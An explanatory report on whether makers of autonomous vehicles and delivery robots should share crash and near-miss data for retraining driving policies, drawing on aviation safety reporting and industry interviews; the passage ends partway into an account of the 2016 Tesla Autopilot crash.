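# Sharing failure data to retrain robots and autonomous vehicles

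## How a reported failure becomes training data

Trained software now drives taxis, steers delivery robots and controls the arms that pick goods in warehouses. When one of these machines fails, its maker can rebuild the event in simulation and train the software on it, so that the machine handles the same situation better next time. Whether other makers' machines also improve depends on who sees the record of the failure and how much of the event it captures.

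The software being retrained is a *policy*, the trained model that turns what a machine senses into what it does. On the road, a policy may run an *automated driving system* (ADS), which does all the driving under stated conditions without a human supervisor, or *Level 2 driver assistance*, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must keep watching and stays responsible. Both kinds of system have an *operational design domain*, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, defines as the conditions in which a system is designed to function, such as certain places, weather or hours. *Retraining* changes a policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model, by training it further on new data, in this case data about failures. A *failure report* is a record of a crash, near miss, rule violation or failed task that someone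 writes for a regulator, a database or a company's own engineers.

### One collision, followed through the loop

Suppose a delivery robot is traveling along a sidewalk at dusk. Trash bins block its way, so it turns down a driveway toward the bike lane. A parked van hides most of the lane. A cyclist comes past the van at 15 miles an hour, the robot's front corner clips her rear wheel, and she falls and breaks a wrist. In a real case from October 2025, Conor Shannon collided with an Avride delivery robot in a Jersey City bike lane and suffered a concussion and a broken clavicle, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee*.

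At the moment of contact, nobody has a complete account of the event. The robot's cameras caught the cyclist for an instant before the van hid her. She saw a robot and then the ground, while someone across the street saw both her and the robot. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) reported that a witness in Jersey City, Sarah Ahern, watched the robot pull into Shannon's path, then blocked it with her leg and photographed it. Sensor logs don't include witness accounts, so this knowledge is lost immediately unless an investigator looks for a witness.

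Robots produce more sensor data than anyone wants to store, so their software typically logs only a short window around a trigger such as a jolt or an emergency stop. For road vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) lists a change to draft UN rules that sets the window for camera images at seven seconds either side of the event. Delivery robots have no uniform rules, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource center, so in this case the maker chooses the window. If the contact is too gentle to set off the trigger, the software saves no log and the process ends here. Suppose it does set off the trigger, and engineers see from the log that the policy detected the cyclist, lost her behind the van, and from then on treated the lane as empty. The log also needs labels. The platform design in *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable,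 and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) links every failed robot run to the type of failure, the step where it occurred, the key frames, the model version and whether engineers have already used it for retraining. Engineers need the model version to tell whether the policy that failed is still running on deployed robots.

Someone then writes up the failure, though it is not always obvious who the report is for. A spokesperson for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told reporters for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) that US federal crash-reporting rules cover motor vehicles, which do not include sidewalk robots. Pennsylvania does require a report to the state within 24 hours. The free-text account in a report, called the *narrative*, leaves things out. After an Avride robot bumped a Philadelphia woman from behind,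 the company told the newspaper that the machine had made "minor contact" while finishing a turn. She said it came at her once or twice more. Both accounts could be true, but neither includes a speed or a distance. In the driveway case, the narrative might omit the van entirely: "Device was crossing a driveway when it and a cyclist made contact. Minor injury."

Engineers or outside researchers next turn the record into a *scenario*, a description precise enough to run in a simulator: the place, the other actors, their movements and starting speeds. The company can measure all this from its log, but an outsider with only the narrative has to guess. If the outsider leaves out the van that hid the cyclist, the faulty policy would pass the test because the cyclist is in plain view throughout. Even a full recording does not guarantee a faithful copy. For *X-World 1.6* (2026), a simulator that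 generates driving video, a paired review of recorded driving failures found better reproduction in some cases, about the same in most, and worse in others.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, took driving policies through nearly all the remaining steps of the loop. They started with a hazard they chose instead of a reported crash. They reconstructed 140 real street scenes in 3D from recorded drives, then inserted a vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, a hazard similar to the driveway problem.

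A single scenario teaches a policy about a single driveway, so engineers vary the light, the position of the van or the speed of the bicycle. A variant can keep the symptom of a failure but lose its mechanism. If the delivery robot skidded on wet pavement into a fully visible cyclist, for example, that would still be a collision at a driveway, but it would teach the policy nothing about cyclists behind vans. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between symptom and mechanism in *Bug2Scenario*. In one of their cases, a car collided with another road user whose route crossed its own. A language model that received only the label of the failure produced a variant in which the car ran a red light instead. When the model also received an explanation of the root cause, the share of variants that strictly kept the mechanism rose by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance (p =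 0.104). With borderline cases included, the share rose by 10.6 points (p = 0.011).

Developers then test the policy. The simplest method is to replay the recording and check what the policy would do at each moment, but the cyclist in the recording can't react to the policy's actions. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo compares this to stepping into a video. In *closed-loop simulation*, the policy's actions change what happens next. If the robot stops short, for example, the cyclist may swerve, and the robot then has to deal with the swerve. The two methods can give very different results. AutoVLA, one of the models that Luo and colleagues retrained, went from 26 to 58 percent collision-free plans when they queried it at fixed moments, but in closed-loop simulation it hit the pedestrian in 75 percent of runs, up from 36 percent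 before retraining. Further training in closed-loop simulation reduced that to 12 percent.

The retraining step itself fits on one line. In *SPHINX* (2026), a method for diagnosing driving failures and training on them, it amounts to this:

new parameters = Update(old parameters; original data ∪ generated failure scenarios)

The original data stay in the training set so that retraining does not degrade the policy's other skills. A failure record contains the wrong behavior, so somebody has to supply a better one, such as creeping past the van until the camera has a view of the lane. Luo and colleagues used a rule-based expert driver that slows before the parked vehicle and brakes when the pedestrian appears. Waymo generates improved alternatives to the driving that its automated critic flags, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

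After retraining, engineers check for new errors, because a model can avoid collisions simply by not moving. Luo and colleagues paired each dangerous scene with a control, the same street with no pedestrian. When they left the controls out of the training of a second model, ReCogDrive, its collision-free score rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but its forward progress on the empty streets fell from 0.669 to 0.224 because it had learned to brake indiscriminately. A robot that stops at every driveway can block the sidewalk for wheelchair users. Models can also lose old skills. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) reports that, in policies engineers had shrunk before deployment, the choice of rehearsal data alone determined which lost driving behaviors came back.

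The last step is release. Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before releasing safety-relevant software updates, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). For US road vehicles, a fix for a safety defect can be a *software recall*, a formal defect filing whose remedy is a software update. Release also exposes the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in the world. Luo and colleagues tested three versions of ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The version that did best in closed-loop simulation, with 86 percent safe passages, passed safely in 2 of 5 track trials. A version that scored 43 percent in simulation passed safely in 4 of 5, and the original in 1 of 5. Five trials per version is a tiny sample, but a team that chose by simulation score would have released a version that did worse on the track than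 the one scoring 43 percent.

### What counts as a failure, and how much of it travels

Crashes are the easiest failures to recognize but, for a careful operator, also the rarest. If the cyclist had swerved in time, the policy would have made the same mistake, but probably nobody would have reported it. Most regulators require documentation only of injury or property damage, so official records usually omit near misses, even though they reveal a system close to its limits. *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of crash and near-miss videos, aims to fill this gap.

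A human takeover, in which a safety driver or remote operator steps in, is harder to interpret because it may mean danger or just caution. California used to collect reports of every such "disengagement" but stopped because they gave no meaningful safety insight, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The state now asks for reports of takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. It also asks for data on hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The braking data is perhaps the nearest thing to an official count of near misses. Rule violations are also recorded. Since July 2026, California police can issue a notice of noncompliance to a driverless car's manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's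 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

When a robot arm fails at a task, such as by dropping a cup, no regulator asks about it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot data, found that researchers frequently discard such runs or label them only coarsely. The survey calls for records that include the moments before the failure, its onset and cause, and any attempt at recovery.

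Whatever the kind of failure, a company can share it at several levels of detail. For the driveway collision they would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the record holds | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor logs | Camera, laser and motor data, plus the policy's own outputs | Find the moment when the policy lost the cyclist |
| Tracks of moving objects | Positions and speeds of robot and cyclist, several times a second | Rebuild the motion, but only guess at why the robot kept going |
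| Scenario | Driveway layout, van, starting speeds and paths | Test any policy on the same situation |
| Narrative | A few sentences | Learn that it happened, and guess the rest |
| Row of statistics | Month, city, maker, "cyclist," "minor injury" | Count it |

Companies guard the data at the top of this table. *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) describes Cornell researchers' interviews with 12 industry employees. According to the researchers, raw video would reveal a company's technical infrastructure. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) found no public failure logs from autonomous vehicles, so it used 1,500 dashcam videos from cars with human drivers instead.

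There is much more data for the bottom of the table. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) uses US federal crash data with 2,703 rows and 137 fields per row, including a narrative. But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares ADS crashes with those of human drivers, has coding rules that require "unknown" for any detail the narrative doesn't mention.

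A failure record that leaves out the cause can mislead retraining. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, and the crashes would look nearly identical in a table of statistics. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of narratives, all three sensor systems on the Serve Robotics machine failed to detect the glass. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that a remote operator at Coco Robotics had steered the other robot through the shelter in poor light. Retraining a policy on the Coco crash without knowing about the operator would correct a decision that the policy never made. After the crashes, Serve changed its software to slow robots near shelters, and Coco gave its operators more training.

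### Raising the baseline and improving the leader

The *safety baseline* is the level of safety of the weakest systems on the market. It can stay the same while the best system improves. For example, if the leading operator has one crash per million miles and the weakest has eight, the baseline stays at eight even if retraining halves the leader's crash rate.

Raising the baseline doesn't always prevent the most crashes. If the leader drives 90 million miles a year and has 90 crashes, while the weakest operator drives 5 million and has 40, halving the leader's crash rate would prevent 45 crashes a year and halving the weakest operator's would prevent 20. The argument for raising the baseline anyway is that cyclists can't choose which operator's robot they encounter.

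Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It practices *fleet learning*, which pools the experience of one operator's machines to improve the policy they all run. Because the whole process from failure to retraining happens inside one company, much less information about each failure is lost between steps. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) leaves open whether Waymo's head start will last or newer rivals will find a faster route.

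Regulators can also set a minimum standard. The UN rules of June 2026 require an automated driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules also required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A minimum standard can keep a bad system off the road, but it does not show engineers how to fix the system. To help them do that, failure data would have to produce *transfer*, an improvement in one machine, company or sector that comes from another's failures.

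Supporters of open sharing want failure records available to every maker, so that other companies can prevent a crash that one company has already had. Those who prefer that each company learn from its own fleet answer that the useful data come from a company's own machines running its own policy, and that these data are a competitive asset. A third group would share only test scenarios, the "exam questions" in the Cornell proposal that Kelley describes, and keep logs and fixes private.

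They disagree about questions that evidence can address. Do the reports available to outsiders contain enough detail to reconstruct the event? Does the reconstruction behave like the real event? Does retraining on it make a policy safer in experiments, and does that improvement hold on the road? If one company's robot learns to look behind the van, does that help other companies' robots?

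## The case for sharing failure data openly

Supporters of open sharing argue that the failures that matter most are rare, so a small operator may drive for years before it meets one. They also argue on moral grounds that if one company's robot has already hit a cyclist behind a parked van, a second cyclist shouldn't have to be injured for another company to learn the same lesson. This learning takes place on public streets, among people who never agreed to take part in product development.

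### Rare hazards and small fleets

If a hazard comes up once per 10 million miles on average, engineers who want ten examples before they trust their diagnosis need about 100 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 5 million miles a year, so it would need about 20 years. Five fleets of that size that pool their records would need about four years.

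expected wait = examples wanted × miles per event ÷ miles driven per year

| Who collects | Miles per year | Wait for the first example | Wait for the tenth | Chance of seeing none in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small fleet | 5 million | 2 years | 20 years | 61% |
| Five small fleets, pooled | 25 million | 5 months | 4 years | 8% |
| One large fleet | 90 million | 6 weeks | 13 months | about 0.01% |

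The waits are averages, and the last column assumes that the events arrive independently and at a constant rate.

Pooling also means fewer people get hurt. The five small companies would go through fifty of these events if each had to collect its own ten examples, but only ten if they pooled. The large operator gains much less. Pooling with all five small fleets would shorten the time it needs to get ten examples from 13 months to about 10, and it would supply nearly four-fifths of the examples itself. So pooling helps the least experienced companies most, which is what raising the safety baseline requires, but the company with the most data has the weakest reason to join.

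Pooling records helps companies collect enough examples of a failure sooner only if the hazard comes from the road rather than the vehicle. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for mandatory data sharing, assumes that it does, and describes dangerous road situations as dangerous "regardless of which particular AV encounters them." That is plausible for a cyclist hidden by a van, but much less so for a crash caused by one company's badly placed camera or a bug in its code. If five fleets have five different bugs, pooling their records doesn't give any of them more examples of its own bug.

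Aviation has the same shortage of examples. NBAA, the US business-aviation association, tells its members that many operators may not generate enough data of their own to understand their risks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, wrote in *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) that accidents had become so few, with no common causes, that it needed more data points. It looked for them in ordinary flights and minor incidents. A car company can do the same with its own near misses and hard braking, which are far more common than crashes, and so shorten the 20-year wait without exchanging records with other companies.

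### The demand after Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Just over a week later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called on Uber to share the sensor data from the crash with its competitors, "so that no autonomous vehicle has to repeat the same mistake."

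The fatal crash in Tempe gave advocates of data sharing a death to cite, but others had called for sharing earlier. Inside Unmanned Systems' *SAFE Says Automakers Should Share Autonomous Vehicle Test Data* covers a commission, chaired by the former US accident investigator Mark Rosenker, that wanted automakers to share test data and meet the standard set by aviation. Ed Bradley, a Toyota manager, said antitrust law and a highly competitive industry were obstacles.

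Nobody outside Uber knew the cause of the crash when EFF wrote. The laser sensor might have missed Herzberg, Uber's cut from seven such sensors to one might have left blind spots, or the bicycle might have confused the vision software. EFF wanted other carmakers, regulators, academic labs and ideally the public to have the data that would answer such questions. At a minimum, it said, companies should share the sensor recordings from just before a collision and from events that could have led to one, such as a takeover by the safety driver or an obstacle that the laser detected and the cameras missed. EFF also raised the possibility of sharing the neural networks themselves. It expected that makers with different sensors could often still train or test on each other's data, though it gave no example.

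EFF would have liked companies to put whole fleets' recordings into shared training sets, but it did not ask for this because it doubted that they could reliably anonymize that much street video. It also argued that pedestrians do not get to choose whether to accept the risk from autonomous vehicles, unlike the pilots who died in early airplanes, who had decided that flying was worth the risk. EFF concluded that the public has a right to know what risk a company is imposing and to demand reasonable steps to reduce it.

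### What mandatory sharing would require

Goedicke and colleagues turned this demand into a set of rules for companies that test on public roads. Drawing on medical ethics, they argue that road testing fits the definition of research in the US rules on human subjects, even though those rules don't bind privately funded companies. Unlike passengers, pedestrians can't consent to the experiment. Emergency researchers face the same problem with unconscious patients, and the US rules let a review board approve their studies if they consult the community first and publish the results afterward. Sharing data would serve a similar purpose for road tests. It would also give the public something in return for bearing the risk of tests whose findings companies now keep to themselves.

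The amount a company has to hand over would grow with the seriousness of the event:

- In ordinary driving, the company supplies roughly what traffic cameras along the route would show, in close to real time.
- When a safety driver takes over, it supplies enough detail for other testing companies to reconstruct the situation and run their own software against it.
- After a collision, it supplies as much as it has, so that others can work out the cause.

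The last two would be due within one to two weeks. Companies would file in an open format, and Goedicke and colleagues point to OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard for describing simulated traffic, as a possible basis. An independent body would run the exchange and decide who may see what. Everyone would get some access, but only some parties would get full access, so even this proposal would not let just anyone download a crash log.

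Goedicke and colleagues expect companies to sue. They think the hardest objection is that forced disclosure takes private property without compensation, because the US Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property. Courts would weigh the economic harm, whether the company could have foreseen the rule, and the kind of government action involved. Goedicke and colleagues think the government wins on all three, partly because they consider the data "peripheral" and believe it reveals nothing about a company's algorithms. That argument is hard to reconcile with the rule for collisions, because a record becomes harder to call peripheral as it becomes more useful for finding a cause. An outsider can't find the cause without the policy's own outputs, and those are a good part of what companies want to hide.

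### How aviation shares its failures

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The warning worked like fleet learning within a single company, making that airline's crews safer but not TWA's.

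The FAA responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976. The FAA pays NASA to run the system because NASA, unlike the FAA, doesn't punish pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process. A pilot, controller or mechanic reports an incident. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may call the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA then removes everything that could identify the person, destroys the original report, and puts selected reports in a public database.

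Reporters get limited protection from penalties, which people sometimes call immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, the pilot has no other violation on record in the previous five years, and the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. Without such protections there would be "a significant loss of safety data," according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing to renew the program.

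NASA cannot order a fix, so it sends alerts to those who can. It has issued more than 8,150 so far, drawn from over 2.3 million reports. For example, after one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA also says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activity during critical phases of flight. It says the number of accidents prevented is impossible to know.

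Two later programs work with whole airlines instead of individuals. The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997, the year after two crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. According to its own slides, CAST aimed to cut the US fatal accident rate by 80 percent by 2007. Manufacturers, airlines, unions and regulators study risks together and agree on "safety enhancements," which airlines then adopt voluntarily.

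The second program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began in October 2007 and is the closest thing in aviation to a pooled failure database. It combines airlines' flight-recorder data and staff reports with radar tracks, weather and public records. Seven airlines joined at the start, and more than 220 operators now take part, according to ASIAS. The nonprofit MITRE holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed. Since 2010 an airline has been able to compare its own record with an anonymous industry norm and see whether it is doing worse.

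The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example of how pooling data can help. Cockpit systems that warn of nearby terrain were sometimes going off when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were learning to ignore them. ASIAS analysts found what caused the false alarms, CAST developed two enhancements, and reports of false alarms fell. Some fixes take years. The FAA adopted an offset approach to one runway at Denver's airport in 2022, after a decade of work on collision risk there.

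### How much of the fall in deaths came from sharing

Advocates usually cite the FAA's figure that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities," but does not say how much each contributed.

ASIAS can't have produced the 83 percent drop, because by its own timeline CAST was already reporting that figure in the fall of 2007, just as ASIAS began. The NASA reporting system may have prevented many accidents, but it can't easily explain the sudden improvement, since it had already been running for two decades, including through the crashes of 1996. That leaves CAST, and in its early years CAST worked mostly from investigations of past accidents, which US investigators publish. So the part of aviation's record that best fits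 the fall in deaths is also the most open part. This helps the advocates, though it differs from the argument they usually make with the 83 percent.

New equipment arrived in the same period, including terrain-warning systems that helped to nearly eliminate crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Chance also affects the numbers. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that a few more or fewer can change a percentage greatly, and a program that starts after a terrible year will tend to look good afterward. Worldwide, the rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. Most of those flights were outside the American programs, but other countries copied the NASA system and Britain has had its own since 1982, so this isn't a clean comparison between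 sharing and not sharing.

The terrain-alarm case is better evidence than the 83 percent figure, even though it is about nuisance alarms and not deaths, because readers can trace it from the pooled data to a cause, a fix and a measured result.

### Where the analogy strains

Most of what airlines share is confidential. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposes to shield information that companies volunteer to ASIAS's successor body from public disclosure indefinitely, including whether a given airline has adopted a recommended fix. The FAA argues that companies would be reluctant to share if the public could see the material, and that what they submit may be incomplete or unreliable. There are exceptions for crimes and reckless conduct, and the FAA can release summaries without names. For near misses, applying aviation's approach to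 cars would therefore mostly mean pooling data confidentially with a trusted organization.

Accident investigations are the public part of the system, but the public record is incomplete. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) found that authorities had released final reports on about 58 percent of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and on only about 41 percent of the fatal ones.

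Advocates of openness can reasonably reply that airlines get confidentiality because they volunteer their data, whereas a government that makes reporting a condition of testing doesn't need to persuade companies to report. But Goedicke and colleagues found California's and Massachusetts's mandatory public reports so vague as to be nearly useless, and they suspect that public access itself encourages the vagueness. They suggest that companies might report more fully to a larger but still limited group of readers. They also describe Singapore, where test vehicles must carry a recorder that stores data in a government-approved format, so a company can't choose what to leave out. A mandatory system may therefore be able to do without secrecy, but only if the rules specify what data companies must provide rather than accept a short written description.

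The NASA waiver doesn't transfer easily to driverless cars either. It protects a person from losing a certificate, but here the reporter would be a company worried about lawsuits. It also excludes accidents, and EFF wanted accident records first.

Aviation's record is evidence that shared failures improve training, procedures and equipment, but it doesn't show whether one company's crash data improves another company's model. A pilot can read one sentence about the Dulles approach and fly it differently that afternoon, whereas engineers have to simulate the event and retrain a policy on it before the policy learns anything. A pilot can also explain over the telephone what she thought the clearance meant, which a policy can't do. Advocates can answer that a sensor log holds much more than a pilot's memory, and that a company with a working fix can install it on every car it runs, while an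 airline has to retrain its crews. Both points are true, but they don't show that the fix will work on a different maker's policy.

Aviation also has cases in which people died even after a warning was shared. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia after an automated flight-control function, acting on a false sensor reading, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Within days Boeing and the FAA told airlines how crews should respond, but Boeing had not changed the software by March 2019, when the same function contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The two crashes killed 346 people. ASIAS's list for 2019 includes a study of the aircraft's risk of runaway stabilizer trim, in which a control surface on the tail moves without the pilot's command. Other airlines had the information but couldn't rewrite Boeing's software. A car company that receives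 a rival's crash record can at least retrain its own policy, but the rival's cars stay dangerous until the rival repairs them.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. This is a harder case for the advocates, because data on near misses there had already been collected. Michigan Public (2025) reported 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the "FAA could have used any time," according to FlightGlobal. ASIAS had begun studying the risk of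 midair collisions in 2008.

A system built to collect examples had gathered thousands of them, which solved the rarity problem in this case. But the FAA neither analyzed them properly nor acted on warnings from its own local controllers, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The investigation also offers some support for sharing data. The Army took little part in safety reporting and had no program to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not know how often its crews flew above the permitted altitude. Homendy (2026) listed the lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety issues in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

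An advocate can fairly say that this was a failure to use shared data, and that sharing less of it would not have made anyone safer. But sharing also needs someone with a duty to read the records and the power to act on them. Aviation partly has this. Airlines may decline a CAST enhancement, but FAA inspectors check whether they have considered the risk it addresses, and can increase surveillance of an airline that hasn't. Goedicke and colleagues propose that regulators regularly review the pooled database and use it to certify new driving systems. If a company ignored a rival's crash, its cars would still have to be tested in the same situation before they could go on the road.

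## The case for learning from one's own fleet

When a crash is caused by the machine rather than the road, as with a badly placed camera, other companies can learn little from the log. A company's own logs come from its own cameras and policy, on the streets where it operates. Its engineers can rerun the software version that failed, change it, and check the fix on the machine that needed it. Turning failures into training data is also expensive, and a company that has to give the result away has less reason to pay for it.

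### From a flagged event to a new release

Engineers first have to find the failures in their fleet's recordings. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the 12 people in the Cornell interviews how they do it. Companies set some triggers in advance and can remotely change their cars' collection settings to capture a particular situation, such as one vehicle overtaking another in a tunnel. Other triggers respond to trouble, such as a driver taking over or a safety driver noting an "uncomfortable side swerve." Some companies stage accidents to get data on them. An outsider can't reset the triggers on another company's cars, so even with full access it would get only the data the owner had chosen to collect.

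Triggers miss some bad driving. To catch it, Waymo relies on its automated critic, which also rates how smoothly the cars turn and brake. The full-size critic is too big to run over hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it and runs them on the driving logs. Riders and local communities also send in complaints.

Engineers then look for more examples of whatever the model gets wrong, a practice called hard-example mining. If a model misreads one image in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 new images adds about one useful example, while a search for images that resemble the failure might add hundreds. One interviewee, who managed data labeling, said her team went through all the images a model had failed on, worked out why, and added more images of that kind to the training set. They then reran the test and moved on to the next problem once the model passed.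 An image that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so the resulting collection is partly a record of where one company's models fail.

Simulation can turn one real scene into many examples. Waymo's engineers can change the scene's weather or time of day with a text instruction, and the simulator produces matching camera and laser data. The driving policy also practices in simulation, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions. According to Waymo, the critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones.

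Outsiders have to take the quality of these private simulators largely on trust. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another self-driving company, rates its simulator 99.7 percent realistic on its own test, which compares the same driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo cites internal benchmarks, and other companies don't share similar measurements.

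After the simulation tests and the safety review, a company that runs its own fleet can release new software to a few cars first and compare them with the rest.

Waymo argues that nothing can replace miles driven with no human in control. When a safety driver takes over to prevent a crash, engineers can't see what the policy would have done next. Human drivers may also handle odd situations without noticing them. These are plausible reasons to prefer one's own driverless miles to test drives, but neither of Waymo's posts compares policies trained with and without driverless miles, and the company has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Waymo has also had to recall its software because of how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, so even a very large fleet doesn't guarantee safe driving.

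### Who pays for the labels

Raw recordings don't come labeled. An interviewee who studies driver distraction pointed out that nothing in the video marks a failed takeover, so analysts have to define the label and find the cases themselves. Another said there was no easy way to look up the 20 situations a vehicle handled worst. The labeling manager's company stopped outsourcing labeling and built a department of 600 to 700 people, all in the United States, for reasons of quality, speed and safety.

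Whether such a department pays for itself depends on a simple comparison:

savings from the company's own safer fleet + value of being ahead of rivals > cost of curating the data

Suppose a company spends $10 million to find, label and reconstruct a year's failures. It saves $7 million because its own cars crash less, and gains $6 million because its cars improve before its rivals' do, for a net gain of $3 million. If a rule makes it share the results with everyone at once, it no longer gains the $6 million and loses $3 million instead. It then cuts the department that does this work, so its rivals don't get the data either.

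The argument holds only if the work costs more than it saves. If fewer crashes saved $12 million, the company would do the work with or without secrecy. General Motors' Cruise had to shrink its robotaxi fleet in 2023 after a series of incidents, which is some evidence that the savings are large.

The argument is also much stronger for curated data than for raw logs. A car records its crash whether or not anybody plans to share the file, and a company required to share only the raw log could still keep its expensive labels private. But companies also object to sharing raw logs, for reasons that emerge in the interviews.

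### Twelve people who work with crash data

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people by video in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Six worked for traditional carmakers or suppliers and six for companies that specialize in automated driving. Their jobs ranged from computer-vision engineer to infrastructure manager.

The interviewees worked almost entirely with their own companies' recordings. None reported using outside crash or near-crash data to design vehicles. Most used public datasets only in minor ways, such as for publicity or benchmarks. One said that even the biggest companies "still only have their data." The specialists had more support for this work, including teams that monitored data as it arrived. Hauke Sandhaus told Kelley that he had expected the companies to have much more in common.

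The interviewees didn't think privacy was the real obstacle. Most of their companies already blurred faces, and some thought stronger protection was feasible. Storage and computing costs also seemed manageable to them. Two other barriers mattered more, and the first is that data reveals how a company builds its cars:

| What a rival could work out | How the data gives it away |
|---|---|
| What the company counts as dangerous | The events it chose to collect. One team searched for people lying on the ground, a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist |
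| How its sensors and models work | The format and labels, and recordings from prototypes it has not released |
| Where its software is weak | The failures its engineers are trying to fix |
| Who might be liable | Recordings of drivers on their phones or breaking the law |

Companies also guard some of this knowledge in court. In one trial over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, the company tried to keep a deposition out, arguing that it contained "sensitive trade secrets," according to Electrek.

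The second barrier is that employees regard safety knowledge as a competitive edge. "The data is the new gold," said one, because whoever develops a solution first gets to market first. Several said that identifying a safety problem can take longer than solving it, so a well-chosen set of failures already contains part of the solution. Companies also keep recordings whose value they haven't worked out yet. The secrecy extends inside companies, where sharing data between teams is political.

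Yet all twelve saw benefits in sharing. One complained about the number of autonomous cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting "the same data over and over." Another remarked that everybody thinks they have a unique advantage. Between them, the interviewees claimed leads in labeling, anonymization, simulation and many other areas. Some of these leads must be smaller than the companies believe, and a company that overestimates its lead will also overestimate what it would lose by sharing.

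Twelve interviews can show what reasons exist inside the industry, but not how common each one is. The researchers found people through their own networks, which probably favored those willing to talk, and they describe the results as a Western view. They usually interviewed one person per company, who worked with data and may have had no say over disclosure. The paper describes all twelve interviewees as company employees but lists one as a university professor. Most importantly for the economic argument, the interviews recorded what people believe about competition, and nobody measured whether a company spends less on safety data when it has to share it.

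### The same crash, three years apart

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck at 74 miles an hour near Williston, Florida. The truck was turning left across his lanes, and the car passed underneath its trailer, which tore off the roof and killed him. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, and neither he nor the car braked.

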